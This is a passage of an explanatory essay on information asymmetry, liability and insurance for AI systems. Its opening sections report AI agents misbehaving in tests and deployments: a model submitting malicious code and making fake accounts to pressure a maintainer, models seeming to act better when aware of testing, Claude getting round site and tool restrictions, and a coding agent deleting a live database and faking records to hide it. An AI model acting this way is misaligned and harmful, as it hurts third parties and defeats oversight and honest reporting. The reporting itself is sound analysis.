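AISI ran the test 122 times. According to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet in 10 of those runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. The other models therefore did so in one of their 79 runs. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious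 code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

This rate shows how much the risk of one model can depend on its deployment. It doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves for customers, because AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off.

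*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in simulations to find out why it happened. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers showed similar results, although the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. A developer therefore can't find out how a model will act just by asking it.

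Good test results can also be hard to interpret. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The cause could be better training or greater awareness of being tested. If it is awareness, the models may be riskier in real use than in tests, and neither the developer nor an outside tester can yet say by how much.

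The second report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), covers less serious behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

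Anthropic left out the names of the affected organisations and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. So a developer can have good reasons to publish only part of what it knows, but outsiders can't easily tell whether its reasons are good or just convenient.

Developers can also overlook evidence in their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and in July disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained access to real systems. The tests were supposed to be offline, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The search missed some transcripts, and in August, while preparing records for the independent evaluator METR, Anthropic found a fourth case from January. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the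 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

Adverse selection is weaker when even the better-informed side doesn't know its own risk, because a developer can't take advantage of a fault it hasn't found. The fault does just as much harm, though. Moral hazard can also affect how hard a developer looks for faults. If it bears little of the harm and would have to publish whatever it finds, it has less reason to search 481 million transcripts.

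### What deployers know

Businesses that deploy a model know which tools it can use, what it may do without permission and whether anyone checks its work. Trout and colleagues describe a coding agent at the software company Replit that deleted a live database after being told to make no changes, then faked about 4,000 records to cover it up. The damage from a failure like this depends partly on whether the business has a recent backup and whether it gave the agent access to the live database.

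Outsiders see little of the controls a company puts on its AI system. Two companies might offer financial advice through similar voice agents, with only one filtering the agent's answers and having a person review the difficult calls. A customer or an insurer can ask about these controls, but a company with weak ones has a reason to exaggerate them.

A deployer therefore resembles a person in the partner model more than a developer does. Its oversight habits are fairly lasting, it knows more about them than others do, and they affect how much harm it causes. This could matter most in insurance, because an insurer must set a company's premium before seeing how the company's AI agents perform.

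### Who would buy AI insurance

Businesses can be liable for what their AI systems do. Air Canada, for example, had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot invented. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers who cover such losses face a high risk of adverse selection, because careful businesses will correctly judge that they are being overcharged and decline the cover, while careless ones will buy it.

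Suppose there are 60 careful businesses, each with an expected loss of $40,000 a year, and 40 careless ones, each with an expected loss of $100,000. Each will pay up to 25% more than it believes its expected loss to be. A single premium would have to be $64,000 to break even across all of them. The careful businesses will pay at most $50,000, so they leave and only the careless ones stay, as in the health insurance example.

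This assumes that careless businesses know they are careless. Trout lists overconfidence among the biases common in a young industry with many venture-backed startups. If the careless businesses think their expected loss is only $30,000, they will pay at most $37,500. An insurer that charges $45,000 will then sell only to the careful businesses and make a profit, an outcome called advantageous selection.

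The insurer would be happy with this result, but it could be bad for everybody else. The 40 careless businesses cause $4 million of expected losses a year, all of it uninsured, compared with $2.4 million from the 60 careful ones. If a careless business can't pay for the harm it does, its victims bear the loss.

Surveys give weak evidence for both adverse and advantageous selection. Trout and colleagues cite one in which over 90% of business leaders said they needed insurance designed for generative AI, and more than two thirds were willing to pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. In another, about 60% admitted to deliberately slowing their use of AI because they worried about errors. If these cautious leaders also want insurance most, selection could be advantageous, as in long-term care insurance. But we would need to know how good each company's controls are to tell whether careful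 companies are the ones buying insurance.

Most businesses haven't yet had to make this choice. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent coverage", meaning that older policies for things like cyberattacks or professional negligence covered it without mentioning it. A business that gets AI cover automatically reveals nothing about its risk by having it. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from these policies, and adverse selection is more likely to appear as insurers do this and sell separate cover for AI.

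A business has less reason to prevent its AI agents' mistakes when its existing policy covers them at no extra charge, so moral hazard can arise without separate cover. Insurers may not realise this. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey only one business in five reported mature oversight of autonomous agents.

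### Can insurers make AI safer?

An insurer can counteract moral hazard by making policyholders bear part of each loss, charging them less if they have good controls, or refusing to pay when they break the policy's terms. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm when these efforts outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. He expects insurance to have the greatest potential for catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders. Market pressure already gives companies some reason to avoid smaller product failures, since these hurt their customers.

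Anaesthesia is an encouraging precedent. After premiums rose in the 1970s, American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists began a project that pooled confidential claims to find out what was going wrong. Insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted the recommended practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues say experts widely regard the project as a major cause of the decline, although other medical advances presumably helped.

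Cyber insurance is a less encouraging example and probably a closer match. Insurers kept their data to themselves for years and failed to agree on minimum security controls. For businesses that have it, cyber insurance covers only 28% of the losses in an average breach.

Trout is the lead author on both papers about AI insurance and works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could profit if more businesses bought such insurance. Several other contributors to the 2026 paper work for insurers. Their warnings about adverse selection are still credible, because adverse selection is an obstacle to the product they want to sell. Their forecast that companies could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 deserves more caution.

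### Claims and incident data

An insurer could test for adverse selection in AI insurance by comparing customers who hold the same policy but faced different prices, as Einav and colleagues describe. This test requires many separate AI policies and several years of claims.

Developers and deployers have detailed logs of their own failures, while academic groups rely on public reports. Those reports are incomplete because many lawsuits end in private settlements, and an agent that gives plausible wrong answers may cause losses that nobody notices. Trout and colleagues want insurers to combine their claims data with public reports in a shared database, and say that some large brokers have started similar programmes.

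They also built an index of publicly known AI incidents and compared it with an index of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. They warn that the data is too noisy for strong conclusions. The incident index also doesn't show who buys insurance, and it counts incidents without weighting them by damage. The worst incidents seem to be getting worse, from an invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

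A simulation can't fill this gap unless it models selection. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, simulated 300 firms that used a language model to decide whether to adopt AI and insure it. By the end, 84% of firms had adopted AI when insurance was available, compared with 75% when it wasn't, and the average number of bankruptcies fell from 4.3 to 1.3 with insurance. But the simulation held adverse selection and moral hazard constant, so the results show what insurance could achieve if neither problem got worse.

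### Which remedy fits which problem

Because several different things can go wrong, no one policy deals with all of them.

| Remedy | Problem it fits best | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Buyers can't compare the quality of AI systems | Faults the developer hasn't found, and harm to people other than the buyer |
| Audits | Insurers and customers can't see a deployer's controls | Changes made after the audit |
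| Liability | Companies don't bear the cost of the harm they cause | Harm greater than a company can pay for |
| Minimum standards | Some companies would take too little care even if liable | Standards that are too weak or apply to the wrong company |

Disclosure works best when poor quality hurts the buyer, as in the lemons experiment. It does much less to prevent harm to third parties, because a fully informed buyer might still choose a more dangerous model if it was cheaper and someone else would bear the damage.

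In the insurance example, if a $5,000 audit reliably identified careful businesses, an insurer could cover them for $45,000, which they would pay. Real audits aren't this reliable. More than 500 firms in the UK sell checks on AI systems, but few if any are accredited by the national body. Unlike insurers, these firms don't pay when a system they approved fails. An annual audit may also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues say the length of task that agents can complete is doubling about every four months, which would make it eight times as long by the next audit.

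Outside scrutiny can still help a developer learn about its own model. Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it was gathering records to share with METR.

Liability addresses moral hazard most directly, and gives companies a reason to look for faults as well as fix known ones. Compulsory insurance can extend liability to harm that a company couldn't pay for itself. It also prevents overconfident companies from going without cover, although careful companies subsidise careless ones unless the insurer can tell them apart.

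The effect of a minimum standard depends on who has to meet it. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari model a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a downstream company that adapts it for a particular use. They find that a weak standard imposed only on the downstream company can make the final product less safe than it would be with no standard.

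A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose each point of safety, up to six, brings each company $3 million in sales. A point costs the developer $2 million to provide and the downstream company $4 million. With no standard, the developer provides six points and the downstream company adds nothing. The developer makes $6 million, which is $18 million in sales minus $12 million in costs. Now suppose the law requires the downstream company to sell a product with at least five points. If the developer provides none, the downstream company has to provide all five, assuming the product is still worth selling. The developer then makes $15 million because it spends nothing on safety. Safety falls from six points to five, and providing it costs $20 million instead of $12 million.

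If the developer's own model also had to reach five points, the developer would have to pay for those points itself and would choose to go on to six, as before. A standard of eight points for the downstream company alone would raise safety, but it would cost $32 million, which might drive the company out of business. Laufer and colleagues find that stronger standards for both companies can leave both better off, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

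None of the four remedies does much about correlated failure. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a fault in the underlying model, at least for now. This protects insurers but leaves deployers with the risk they can do least about. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that.

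Trout proposes requiring the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes through a specialised insurer, preferably one they own jointly. Because the insurance would be mandatory, the safest developers couldn't leave the pool. Each developer would also have a reason to monitor the others, because it would help pay for their accidents. American nuclear operators set up something similar after the Three Mile Island accident, and serious incidents have since declined sharply. But a pool with so few members can't spread a very large loss widely, so governments would probably still have to cover the worst cases.
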